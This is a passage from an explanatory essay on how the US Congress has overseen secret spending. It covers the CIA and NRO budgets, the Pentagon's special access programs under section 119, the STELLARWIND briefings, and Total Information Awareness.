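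Cannon and Taber had both toured Oak Ridge in 1945, and Taber had threatened the CIA's funding in 1953, so Dulles was talking to men who knew how to ask about secret money. But he told them at a much later stage than Stimson had told congressional leaders in 1944, when Stimson needed a new appropriation. Dulles already had his money, a signed contract and flying aircraft, so the four members could only object to a program that existed.

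The Soviet government tracked the first spy flights over its territory in July 1956 and sent a protest within days. Most American legislators and voters did not learn of the flights for nearly four more years.

The same thing happened with the CIA's next spy plane, which was much faster and whose military version President Johnson revealed in 1964. Senator Gordon Allott, a Colorado Republican on the Appropriations Committee, was embarrassed to learn that senior colleagues had known about such "black funds". He asked how the Pentagon could call its budget tight while hiding as much as $1 billion for this plane. Russell answered that the money had been spread over five or six years and that telling the whole committee might have caused a leak. He also said that knowing about it had been "a source of tremendous worry to me".

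Allott had a good point. He needed to know about the $1 billion to judge whether the Pentagon had anything to spare, but he did not need to know the plane's speed or altitude.

### Why Richardson could not sue

Taxpayers might also have challenged the system by invoking the constitutional duty to publish accounts, but the Supreme Court blocked this in *United States v. Richardson* (1974). William Richardson, the taxpayer who had asked the Treasury for the CIA's accounts, argued that without them he could not follow what the government was doing or vote intelligently. A federal appeals court had allowed his suit to proceed.

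The Supreme Court applied a test from a 1968 case in which it had let taxpayers challenge federal aid to religious schools. Under that test, taxpayers could sue if they were challenging Congress's use of its power to tax and spend and could point to a specific constitutional limit on that power. The majority held that Richardson did not meet the test because he objected to the 1949 act's accounting rules, not to anything the CIA had bought.

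Chief Justice Warren Burger recognized that if Richardson could not sue, perhaps nobody could. He took this as a sign that the Constitution left the matter to Congress and, in the end, to voters. Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He thought the clause could be read as creating a duty to provide information, and that a person who is refused information he is owed has an ordinary legal complaint.

Burger's answer is somewhat circular, because voters would have to punish Congress for hiding accounts without seeing what was in them. They could still object to the secrecy itself, and Congress could repeal the 1949 act at any time. In October 1975 the House debated a proposal to publish the CIA's budget. Edward Koch of New York recalled asking Richard Helms, when Helms was the CIA's director, whether the agency's money might be hidden under Social Security. Helms had replied that they had not used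 that one yet, but it was not a bad idea. The House rejected the proposal by 267 votes to 147.

### The permanent intelligence committees

The Church Committee, set up in 1975 after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, recommended a permanent committee to oversee intelligence. The Senate created one in May 1976 and the House followed in July 1977.

The new committees had their own staffs and were set up specifically to oversee intelligence, whereas Russell and his colleagues had supervised the CIA alongside the military. Each year the new committees also wrote a bill authorizing intelligence spending, with the amounts in a classified annex. In 1980 Congress required the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed".

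Congress kept the CIA's power to move money, but the U.S. Code's *Limitation on transfer of funds between CIA and Department of Defense* bars the CIA and the Defense Department from shifting funds to an intelligence activity other than the one they justified to Congress unless they notify the appropriations committees.

These changes gave many more members a regular look at the budget, usually before the money was spent, whereas Dulles had informed only four people. But the committees still relied on the agencies' own budget papers, and in 1994 the Senate committee found out how much it could miss.

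### The National Reconnaissance Office and its building

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates American spy satellites. The government founded it in 1961 and kept its existence classified until 1992, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) Headquarters, Virginia*. Newspapers had nevertheless mentioned it since the 1970s.

On August 8, 1994, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee revealed that the NRO had nearly finished a headquarters near Dulles airport in Virginia, with four towers and a million square feet of space. The Virginian-Pilot reported that the only sign outside bore the name of Rockwell, a defense contractor. Senator John Warner of Virginia, the committee's senior Republican, visited and said, "I saw it and I still can't believe it." The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994)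 put the cost at $310 million, while Washington Technology (1994) reported that an audit the senators had obtained showed a total above $350 million.

Senators said the NRO had not told them about the building. In remarks printed in the Congressional Record (1994), Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former member of the committee, told the Senate that this was "not new" and recalled an earlier time when the agencies had been "very much less than candid". Martin Faga, who ran the NRO until 1993, disagreed. He said that Congress had approved the building in 1990 and that it was under budget.

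The House Intelligence Committee sided with the NRO on the main charge, that officials had deceived Congress by never mentioning the building. After a public hearing, its chairman, Dan Glickman, rejected that charge on the House floor, though he acknowledged that members might dislike some of the NRO's procedures (Congressional Record).

Both sides could find support in the paperwork. The NRO had made budget submissions on the building since the project began, and the record of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on NRO Headquarters Project* (1994) includes them. But a joint review by the CIA and the Pentagon later found that the NRO had not presented the building as a new initiative, as normal intelligence budgeting required. The reviewers found no intent to mislead. Spread over four years, $310 million comes to less than $80 million a year, which is easy to overlook in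 the budget of an agency that spends several billion.

So "never told" was too strong, but the senators had reason to be angry, because a committee that approves a general support budget has not really decided to build a headquarters. Warner and the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, proposed to cap the project at $310 million and withhold $50 million of the NRO's "miscellaneous support" money until the executive branch finished its review, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994).

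### The unspent billions

The senators' questions about the building led to the much larger discovery that the NRO had been accumulating unspent money that Congress had granted for satellites. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a Senate aide called this money a "pot of gold". Congressional staff believed that some of it had helped pay for the headquarters.

In the fall of 1995 press reports put the balance at more than $1 billion, and by January 1996 the figure had grown to more than $2 billion. In February the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence removed the NRO's director and deputy director. In May intelligence officials acknowledged a balance of about $4 billion, nearly twice what they had previously reported to Congress and about 13 times the building's $310 million cost.

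The NRO had reason to keep some money in reserve, because satellites take years to build and launches can fail. But it kept separate books for its secret programs, so each program could hold its own reserve without anyone adding up the total. This internal secrecy left the agency's own leaders unsure how much money they had, while Congress kept approving new funds for the agency even though it already held billions of dollars.

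This was a worse failure of oversight than the building, though it attracted less ridicule. The intelligence committees knew that the NRO existed, what it did and what it asked for each year, but they did not know how much unspent money it had. They needed that figure to decide how much more to give it.

### The published totals

The US government first released a total for intelligence spending, $26.6 billion, in 1997, after a lawsuit by the Federation of American Scientists. It released another total the next year and then stopped. As late as February 2007, the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* (2007) noted that neither Congress nor the executive branch regularly published the total.

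Congress changed that later in the year, on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the director must now disclose, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, how much Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program. This program pays for the CIA, the NRO and other work that serves the whole government. A separate Military Intelligence Program supports the armed forces, and the Pentagon voluntarily publishes that program's total.

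| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024, appropriated | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2026, requested | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The 2024 and 2026 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2027 figures come from ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, which the Pentagon issued under its new secondary name, the Department of War.

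Congress does not always give the intelligence agencies all the money they request. It gave the Military Intelligence Program $30.9 billion for 2026, $2.7 billion less than requested (Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). It gave the National Intelligence Program $73.3 billion for 2025 (ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025).

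The totals do not show how much each agency gets, what it buys or how much it has left unspent. They also exclude secret weapons programs outside intelligence, which have their own reporting rules.

The 2027 request is a good test of the old argument that publishing even a total would help an enemy. The military program's request rose by almost half in a year, and the Pentagon said only that the money was "aligned to strategic priorities". A foreign analyst can see from the total that something has changed, but not whether the money is for satellites, aircraft or salaries. Most of the witnesses who told the Senate in 1977 that such changes would reveal little seem to have been right. American voters can't tell from the total where the extra $16.4 billion would go either.

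## Special access programs and the law that made the Pentagon report them

Much of the Pentagon's secret weapons work outside intelligence takes place in special access programs. Until the late 1980s, Congress learned about these programs mostly by asking, and only members whom the Pentagon had agreed to brief could ask. A law passed in December 1987, now section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, made the Pentagon give Congress a yearly list of the programs and their costs. That requirement ended in 2021, but other parts of the law remain in force.

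### How a program is created

A special access program is a set of security rules that can protect several technologies. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows these rules only when a law requires them, or when particular information faces an exceptional threat and ordinary classification cannot protect it. The Pentagon groups the programs under broad headings called umbrellas, which it divides into compartments and sub-compartments.

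The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out the steps for creating a program. A military service or senior Pentagon office first asks a central office to open a project. The requester then has 45 days to submit a plan that includes a plain-language description of the secret, the reasons ordinary security is not enough and when the special protection could end. A working group of officials considers whether the secret fits into an existing program, needs a new one or does not qualify. If nobody decides within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver. The deputy secretary of defense must approve a program for anything "new and novel".

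The process was looser in 1989. According to Maroni, the head of a military service or a deputy under secretary could approve a program in writing after hearing why normal security was inadequate. The approval expired after five years unless renewed. Some members of Congress thought approval was too easy to get and suspected that officials used the process to avoid purchasing rules and oversight.

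### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The Pentagon admits that an acknowledged program exists but keeps its details secret, as it did with the B-2 bomber. The existence of an unacknowledged program is classified, as the F-117A fighter's was until 1988. Both labels describe what the public may know, and the Pentagon must report both kinds of program to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

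A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, on the grounds that reporting it would harm national security. Only the senior members of the defense committees and a few of their staff learn about it. Dozens of legislators can know about an unacknowledged program that has not been waived, even though it is completely hidden from the public.

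### The growth of the 1980s

The House Armed Services Committee calculated that funding for "black" programs increased eightfold between 1981 and 1986. Its chairman, Les Aspin, said a major part went to the B-2 and the Advanced Cruise Missile. GAO identified roughly 200 approved special access programs, some of which covered several projects. Others had no budget of their own, because the Pentagon could pay for a secret feature of an aircraft from the aircraft's ordinary funding.

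The rise in spending did not necessarily mean that there were more secret programs, since, as Maroni pointed out, a program's costs would be expected to rise as it moved from development into production. But few people in Congress could check which explanation was right. Her research indicated that no committee staff member had access to every program, while the Pentagon maintained that Congress collectively knew about all of them. If both statements were true, it would have been hard for any staff member to add up the total or notice that two programs were doing the same work.

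In 1987 Congress combined several proposals in the annual defense bill. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat in the House, wanted a report on every existing program and then yearly notice of new ones. Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut wanted yearly descriptions, milestones and costs. Aspin obtained regular cost reports on three large programs, including the B-2. The Pentagon considered a new law unnecessary.

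### What section 119 requires

Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the Pentagon to report, by March 1 each year, the total amount requested for these programs. For each program, the report must briefly describe the work and its main milestones and give the cost in every past year. It must also estimate the total cost, and the cost in the current year and each of the next five.

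British MPs never received figures like these for Chevaline. A committee that kept the annual reports could see that an estimate had risen fivefold, but the law does not require the Pentagon to explain why.

Clause (b) requires the Pentagon to report on each new program by February 1, justify the special protection and estimate the total cost. The report must also identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. Members who read it could question duplicate spending, such as the Air Force paying for something the Navy already had.

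Under clause (c), the Pentagon must tell the committees at least 14 days before it changes a program's classification or makes secret information about it public, except in exceptional circumstances. The 1987 version allowed the Pentagon to report such changes up to 30 days afterwards. Clause (d) requires prompt notice when the Pentagon changes its criteria for creating special access programs.

Clause (f), which Congress added in 1990, is probably the most important. It bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The committees cannot veto the program, but they have time to object before it has contracts and a workforce, a chance members of Congress did not have with the U-2.

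The Pentagon seems to apply this clause narrowly in its instructions. It treats every compartment and sub-compartment as a program in its own right, but mentions the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas, which it expects to be rare. Officials must also notify the committees of other changes in what the programs protect, but the instructions give no waiting period for these. The law does not make this distinction. If officials follow the instructions literally, an expensive new technology could start under an existing umbrella before the committees have had 30 days to consider it.

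### The waiver

Clause (e) lets the secretary leave information out of the reports required by clauses (a), (b) and (c) if the secretary decides, case by case, that including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give that information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. This group is different from the Gang of Eight, the leaders who may be the only members of Congress told about the most sensitive covert actions.

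The Federation of American Scientists says eight members of Congress may learn of a waived program. That matches the 1987 law, which covered two armed services committees and two appropriations subcommittees. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Congress added the full appropriations committees in 1990. The current wording therefore covers twelve posts, though one person may hold two of them.

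The waiver does not mention the 30-day wait in clause (f), so on a plain reading the Pentagon must notify the defense committees before starting even a waived program. This is hard to reconcile with the usual description of waived programs as exempt from normal notification. But clause (f) does not specify what the notice must contain, so the Pentagon could perhaps comply with a notice that reveals almost nothing and give the substance only to the committees' leaders.

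### The end of the annual report

In 2015 Congress decided to end many of the reports that defense bills had required from the Pentagon. The next year it temporarily spared some of them, including the two yearly reports on special access programs. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2020) lists the spared reports, with more than 60 entries for Title 10 alone. Nearly all of them were to end by December 31, 2021. Congress exempted a few documents from that deadline, such as the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan, but not the reports under clauses (a) and (b).

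The general cutoff therefore applied to the annual report. Section 119 still says that the secretary "shall submit" it, so the change is easy to miss. In a copy of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in August 2025, only an editors' note points to the law that ended the requirement. The long list makes the change look more like housekeeping than a deliberate choice to know less about secret weapons.

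The Pentagon may well still send the reports. Its 2024 instructions refer to congressional reporting requirements and commit it to giving the committees any additional material they request within their jurisdiction. Committees that control the Pentagon's money can also insist on receiving the reports. But an official who stopped sending the yearly list would apparently no longer be violating section 119.

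The lapse also weakens the rule on waived programs. The secretary must inform the committees' leaders when waiving information that a report would otherwise have to include. If the law no longer requires the yearly reports, there is arguably nothing to waive, and the leaders have a weaker legal claim to the withheld information. The Pentagon's instructions are written as if the old arrangement continues, and nobody appears to have tested the point.

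A law enacted on December 27, 2021, four days before the reports lapsed, bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction, including special access programs. This right is broad, but a member needs some idea that a program exists before asking to see it, and the yearly list had provided that.

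### Rules for other secret programs

The 2021 protection is part of section 119a, which Congress created in 2016 for programs under "alternative compensatory control measures". These are extra limits on who may see classified information, such as a list of approved people, that officials can impose without creating a special access program. Without section 119a, officials could have used them to restrict a program and avoid the reports that section 119 required.

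PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* reproduces the text, which largely copies section 119, including the yearly reports, the waiver and the 30-day wait. The text also has an emergency exception that section 119 lacks. If waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, the secretary may start the program and notify the committees within 10 days.

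The Section 119a report is not on the list of reports that ended in 2021. On paper, the Pentagon must still report every year on the programs that section covers, but not on its special access programs, which generally have stricter security.

Nuclear weapons work has its own law because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, belongs to the Department of Energy. *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the agency's head to report on its special access programs to the defense committees by February 1 each year, including the total amount requested. The 2021 cutoff applied to reports from the Pentagon, so it should not have affected this one. A 1993 law requires yearly reports from most other agencies that run special access programs, but not from the intelligence agencies, which the intelligence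 committees oversee.

### The A-12

The Navy's A-12, known early on as the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, was a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. It is a hard test of the system because Congress watched it unusually closely. It was one of the three programs for which Aspin had obtained regular cost reports. In 1988 Congress made part of the A-12's funding conditional on certification that the Navy had budgeted enough to take part in testing a new Air Force fighter. Maroni wrote in 1989 that GAO was examining the A-12 and that any member of Congress could ask for data on it.

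In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a fixed-price contract worth more than $4 billion to develop the A-12. The plane was too heavy, and the work fell behind schedule. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, finished a review of the Pentagon's main aircraft programs and told Congress that the A-12 was in reasonable shape. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the contract's price ceiling by more than they could absorb.

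Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into what had gone wrong. He found that cost analysts had already seen signs of a large overrun, but managers had given their superiors more optimistic figures. Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, before any had flown.

Congress got the reports it had asked for, but they did not help much because Cheney could not pass on bad news that his subordinates had kept from him. An annual report under section 119 would presumably have repeated the optimistic estimates. Secrecy may have made the problem worse by limiting how many people could compare the figures. But Beach did not think the pressure to be optimistic was unique to the A-12, and programs without special access rules have hidden overruns too.

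There is a stronger case that secrecy contributed to the engineering problems. The companies argued in court that the government had contributed to the delays by withholding what it had learned about building stealth aircraft in earlier secret programs. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide that claim without exposing military secrets, so it was never resolved. The companies and the government settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

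### Timber Wind

Timber Wind was a project to build a rocket powered by a nuclear reactor. It belonged to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program for defending the United States against missiles, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge its existence. The public learned of it in April 1991, when the Federation of American Scientists obtained documents about it and the press reported them.

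The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing inside the department, then audited the project and concluded in December 1992 that the Pentagon had not adequately justified protecting it as a special access program.

Section 119 was meant to make the Pentagon defend this kind of decision to Congress, and clause (b) required a justification for every new program. But a justification is useful only if someone with the time and knowledge to challenge it does so. The inspector general reached a conclusion after the project had become public, too late for the finding to open it to debate. Legislators would also have wanted independent engineers to consider the safety and environmental questions raised by a flying reactor, but any engineer they consulted would have needed the Pentagon's permission to hear about the project.

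Under the present rules, a committee chaired by the deputy secretary of defense must consider every year whether each special access program still needs its protection and whether each waived program should stay waived. These reviews might catch a program like Timber Wind earlier, but the committee's members are senior Pentagon officials who run or depend on many of the programs they review.

### What members and staff can examine

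The Department of Defense specifies who in Congress may see the programs that fall within a committee's jurisdiction.

| Person | Programs without a waiver | Waived programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and senior minority member of a defense committee | Yes | Yes |
| Staff directors | Yes | Yes |
| Other members of the committee | Yes | Only if the secretary or deputy secretary approves |
| One other staff member for each party | Yes | Only if the secretary or deputy secretary approves |
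| Members outside the defense and intelligence committees | Case by case | Only if the secretary or deputy secretary approves |
| Members' personal staff | No | No |

One security manager on each committee also has access to waived programs. The four party leaders in the House and Senate may each nominate an aide for access. GAO staff may get access for particular projects.

Staff access has improved since 1989 in at least one respect, because the rules now allow some staff to see every program that has no waiver. Access to an umbrella program also includes everything under it except waived parts, so a staff member can compare related programs without making a separate request for each.

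Time is a harder limit. The current number of programs is secret, but if there were still about 200, a staff member who did nothing else would have little more than one working day a year for each. The same people also handle ordinary defense programs, so they probably concentrate on the most expensive special access programs and those that somebody has warned them about, which is sensible but leaves many others with only a quick look. For waived programs, the Pentagon gives its budget justifications only to the staff directors, who also have a committee to manage.

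Records of earlier scrutiny may also be sparse. Maroni found that the committees printed few transcripts of their secret hearings, so a new staff member might be unable to check what officials had promised about a program's cost several years earlier.

The Pentagon also controls much of what the committees learn from the people who work on these programs. Its employees must notify the central office when they brief members or staff. Department of Defense policy bars contractors and their employees from giving Congress any special access material without that office's approval. This helps prevent leaks, but it makes the official figures harder to check. A staff member who doubted the Navy's estimates for a plane like the A-12 would need the Pentagon's permission to see the manufacturers' estimates.

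## Surveillance technology after 2001 and briefings limited to a few leaders

The rules on special access programs let dozens of legislators, and some of their staff, learn about most secret weapons work. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush's administration told a much smaller group, chosen by the White House, about a new surveillance program.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran the program. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had generally required the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. When the White House asked General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, whether he could do more against terrorism, he said he could not under existing law, then described what would be useful and technically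 feasible with more authority.

On October 4, 2001, Bush signed the first authorization for the program, code-named STELLARWIND. It let the NSA collect, without a court order, the content of certain phone and internet communications into and out of the United States. It also covered metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, and The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005.

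### The STELLARWIND briefings

Five inspectors general, from the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and ODNI, later reviewed the program. According to their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Bush wrote that he would inform appropriate members of Congress "as soon as I judge" that national defense allowed it. The first briefing came three weeks after the program began. A more detailed list by the NSA Office of the Inspector General includes these meetings:

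| Date | Members briefed |
|---|---|
| October 25 and November 14, 2001 | Chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees |
| December 4, 2001 | Chairman and senior minority member of the Senate subcommittee on defense appropriations |
| January 29, 2003 | Chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees |
| March 10, 2004 | The Gang of Eight |
| March 12, 2004 | House majority leader |
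| March 9, 2006 | Seven members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, with its two staff directors |

Hayden needed White House permission to clear each member. He said he did more than flip through slides and that the briefings lasted as long as members had questions. The NSA counted about 49 briefings by January 2007. Only 17 took place in the four years before the newspaper story, and the other 32 or so in the 13 months after it.

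Before the story, the members who attended the briefings relied on the program's managers to tell them how well it was working. The NSA's own inspector general did not learn of STELLARWIND until August 2002. An audit his office began in November 2004 found that the process for putting telephone numbers under surveillance was "inherently fragile" because it depended on emails that nobody monitored. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) found no intentional misuse, but did not send this audit to the Senate committee until May 2006 or the House committee until January 2008. It redacted some of its other reports at the White House's request before sending them.

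### Rockefeller's letter

Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became the Senate committee's vice chairman, its senior minority member, in January 2003 (UPI, 2005). His office said he first learned of the program on July 17, 2003, according to a statement reproduced in AMERICAblog's *bush lied during his press conference* (2005). However, the NSA's list shows the vice chairman attending the January 29 briefing. The list identifies attendees by post, not name, so it may record who was supposed to be there, but the two accounts have not been reconciled.

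On July 17 Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. In a passage quoted by Media Matters (2006), he wrote that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". He could not properly evaluate what he had heard because the security restrictions prevented him from getting advice. According to Talking Points Memo, he was not allowed to discuss it with his staff or even with other senators on the committee.

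Rockefeller had been told about the program and its purpose, but he needed a lawyer to judge whether it was legal and an engineer to judge whether it worked as described. The NSA had designed the system to collect communications with at least one end abroad, but its inspector general found that it sometimes collected purely domestic ones by accident.

The legal problem was more serious, and most of the government's lawyers could not examine it either. For the first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's legal advice office with access to the program, and his superior did not know he was working on it. When other lawyers gained access in 2003, they found that Yoo's opinions described some of the activities inaccurately. He had argued that FISA did not apply to wartime operations, but he had not mentioned its provision allowing warrantless surveillance for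 15 days after Congress declares war. That provision would make little sense if the law did not apply in wartime. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's ability to do its job.

### Whether the Gang of Eight rule applied

The legal duty to keep both intelligence committees informed has an exception for covert action, meaning secret efforts to influence events abroad. If the President decides that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests require it, he may report a covert action to the Gang of Eight alone. These are the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate's majority and minority leaders, and the chairmen and senior minority members of the intelligence committees.

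The legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. Critics therefore argued that the exception for covert action could not cover STELLARWIND and that the administration should have informed both committees in full. Defenders relied on a more general provision, which requires agencies to keep the committees informed with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Presidents had long treated this provision as permission to brief only a few leaders on the most sensitive collection programs.

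The critics seem to have the better reading, because Congress would hardly have needed a special exception for covert action if the general provision already let presidents leave out most of both committees. The administration also usually briefed only four people at first, not all eight leaders. The inspectors general describe a meeting of the whole group only in March 2004, more than two years after the program began.

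In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, warned the White House that parts of the program raised "serious issues" about notifying Congress, particularly because Bush was claiming the power to override a law Congress had passed. In 2006 the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee complained to Cheney in a public letter that the administration's position on the program denigrated the authority of Congress.

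### Whether the leaders consented

The administration's main defense was that leaders of both parties knew about the program and let it continue. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping it. In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney said that "everybody in the room signed up to it" and dismissed the letter as Rockefeller's attempt to cover himself.

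Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Senate committee, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Rockefeller replied that he had raised his concerns from the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Roberts also said that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005).

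In Rockefeller's defense, he had no lawful way to use most of those tools. He could not persuade colleagues to cut off money for a program he was forbidden to mention, or ask the committee to investigate it when most members did not know it existed. The seven leaders briefed on the atomic bomb in 1944 could at least have refused the new money officials were requesting, whereas Bush had started STELLARWIND before he told anyone in Congress.

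Rockefeller still had some lawful options, so "no lawful way" is an overstatement. He could have kept pressing Cheney for permission to consult a lawyer, or voted against the annual intelligence bill without saying why. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so he could have objected in a Senate speech. But a speech would have exposed the whole program, and the Senate can punish a member who reveals secrets. These were drastic steps for someone who did not know whether the program was illegal.

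The meeting on March 10, 2004, is the best test of the claim that the leaders agreed. The Justice Department had concluded that some of the activities lacked legal support, and Comey had refused to approve the next renewal. Cheney called the Gang of Eight to the White House that afternoon to tell them about the impasse, but no one from the Justice Department was invited, so the leaders heard only one side of the legal dispute.

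Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, said the consensus at the meeting was to continue. Rockefeller, House minority leader Nancy Pelosi and Senate minority leader Tom Daschle later denied there had been a consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The Justice Department's inspector general did not interview the leaders, so the question remains open. The dispute makes it hard to treat the briefings as proof that the leaders consented.

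Bush renewed the program the next day without Comey's approval. Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, prepared to resign, and within a week Bush agreed to modify or stop the activities that the Justice Department believed lacked legal support. The inspectors general describe no comparable success by a member of Congress. Comey and Mueller could consult lawyers who knew the program, and they could threaten to resign without revealing any secrets. Once the program was public, ordinary members of Congress could also act, and 39 wrote to the Pentagon to ask for a review.

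### Total Information Awareness

Rockefeller also wrote in his letter that "John Poindexter's TIA project sprang to mind" after the briefing, as transcribed by Daily Kos (2005). TIA, or Total Information Awareness, was a research program that Poindexter, a retired admiral, ran at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It was developing software to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and personal records for patterns, a technique called data mining.

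Unlike STELLARWIND, this program was public. Early in 2003 Congress ordered a report on it, which DARPA (2003) delivered in May, having by then renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Members knew enough to argue about the program openly, and in September, after opposition led by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, they voted to end it (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, Government Executive, 2003).

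Section 8131 of the defense appropriation for 2004 barred any federal money for the program, including its components and any successor at another agency (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003). The negotiators from the two chambers also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. They let the agency keep four of the office's projects, including work on war games and foreign languages, which they said were not part of the program.

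But the same section contained an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as described in the bill's classified annex. The intelligence budget funded these tools. The agencies could use them only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence work done wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. These limits applied to using the tools, so the agencies could apparently continue to develop and test them.

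Much of the work went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at the NSA. Harris (2006), in *TIA Lives On*, reported that the program had been "stopped in name only". The group renamed key projects but often kept the same contracts, according to Democracy Now!'s *total information awareness lives on inside*. A $19 million contract to build the prototype system became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a $3.7 million project to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail" (PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*).

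The NSA group took over the experimental network in late 2003 and continued its schedule of tests, but it dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to develop privacy protections, along with work on audit trails, according to *"TIA," NSA* (2006). The public fight over the program had been about privacy, but Congress's vote seems to have removed some of the safeguards while leaving much of the technology in development.

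Oversight also lagged behind the move. Three senators had asked whether DARPA was building in adequate safeguards. The Pentagon's inspector general answered in *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), released on December 12, more than two months after the ban became law. At a hearing in February 2006, Wyden was still asking intelligence officials what had happened to the program, which he had earlier declared over.

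The NSA did not necessarily defy Congress. The exception was in the public text, and Congress had voted for it. If Basketball and Topsail were among the tools described in the annex, the law allowed them. But a member who had read only section 8131 could not tell whether the exception covered a few minor tools or most of the program.

### How binding a classified annex is

Bush signed the bill on September 30, 2003, and disputed the annex's legal force the same day. A law must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature, and he argued that the annex only accompanied the bill. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (Bush, 2003), he therefore said he would treat section 8131's reference to the annex as "advisory in effect". Under that reading, the executive branch could decide for itself which tools fell under the exception. The public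 limits on how agencies could use those tools were still law.

In *Classified Legislation*, Rudesill (2016) agrees that an annex is not law by itself, but argues that Congress can give it legal force by referring to it in a public law. He found 124 provisions in 68 laws over 36 years that could reasonably be read as doing so, and cites the replacement for Total Information Awareness as an example. Some of these laws incorporated the whole annex, but Section 8131 only referred to the annex's description of one program, which made it easier for Bush to argue that the annex was not binding.

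Intelligence officials take a narrower view than Rudesill but accept that part of an annex can be binding. Robert Litt, ODNI's general counsel, explained in a letter quoted in Secrecy News' *ODNI* that the annual intelligence bill expressly incorporates the table of authorized amounts in its annex, so that table is law. The rest of the annex states the committees' views, and agencies usually follow it out of respect for Congress. A committee aide agreed with Litt on the law but said the committees considered the whole text "binding in practical terms". An agency that ignored it would face the same committees over its next budget.

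That pressure works only if someone on a committee compares the annex with what the agency is doing. Rudesill says few members read the annexes. As of 2016 the government had never published one, even with parts blacked out, so outsiders cannot check whether Basketball and Topsail were the tools Congress had agreed to keep.

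## Dimona and Iran-Contra, two secret programs paid for outside the budget

The programs described so far spent money that a legislature had approved, even when few members knew its purpose. A government can avoid needing that approval by using off-budget money, which comes from donors, foreign states or sales. Israel paid for much of the early work on its nuclear reactor at Dimona this way in the late 1950s. In the mid-1980s, President Reagan's White House staff used the same method to supply a war in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off the money. The Nicaraguan operation did not involve new technology, but congressional investigators traced much of its money, which nobody has done for Dimona.

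### The donors who paid for Dimona

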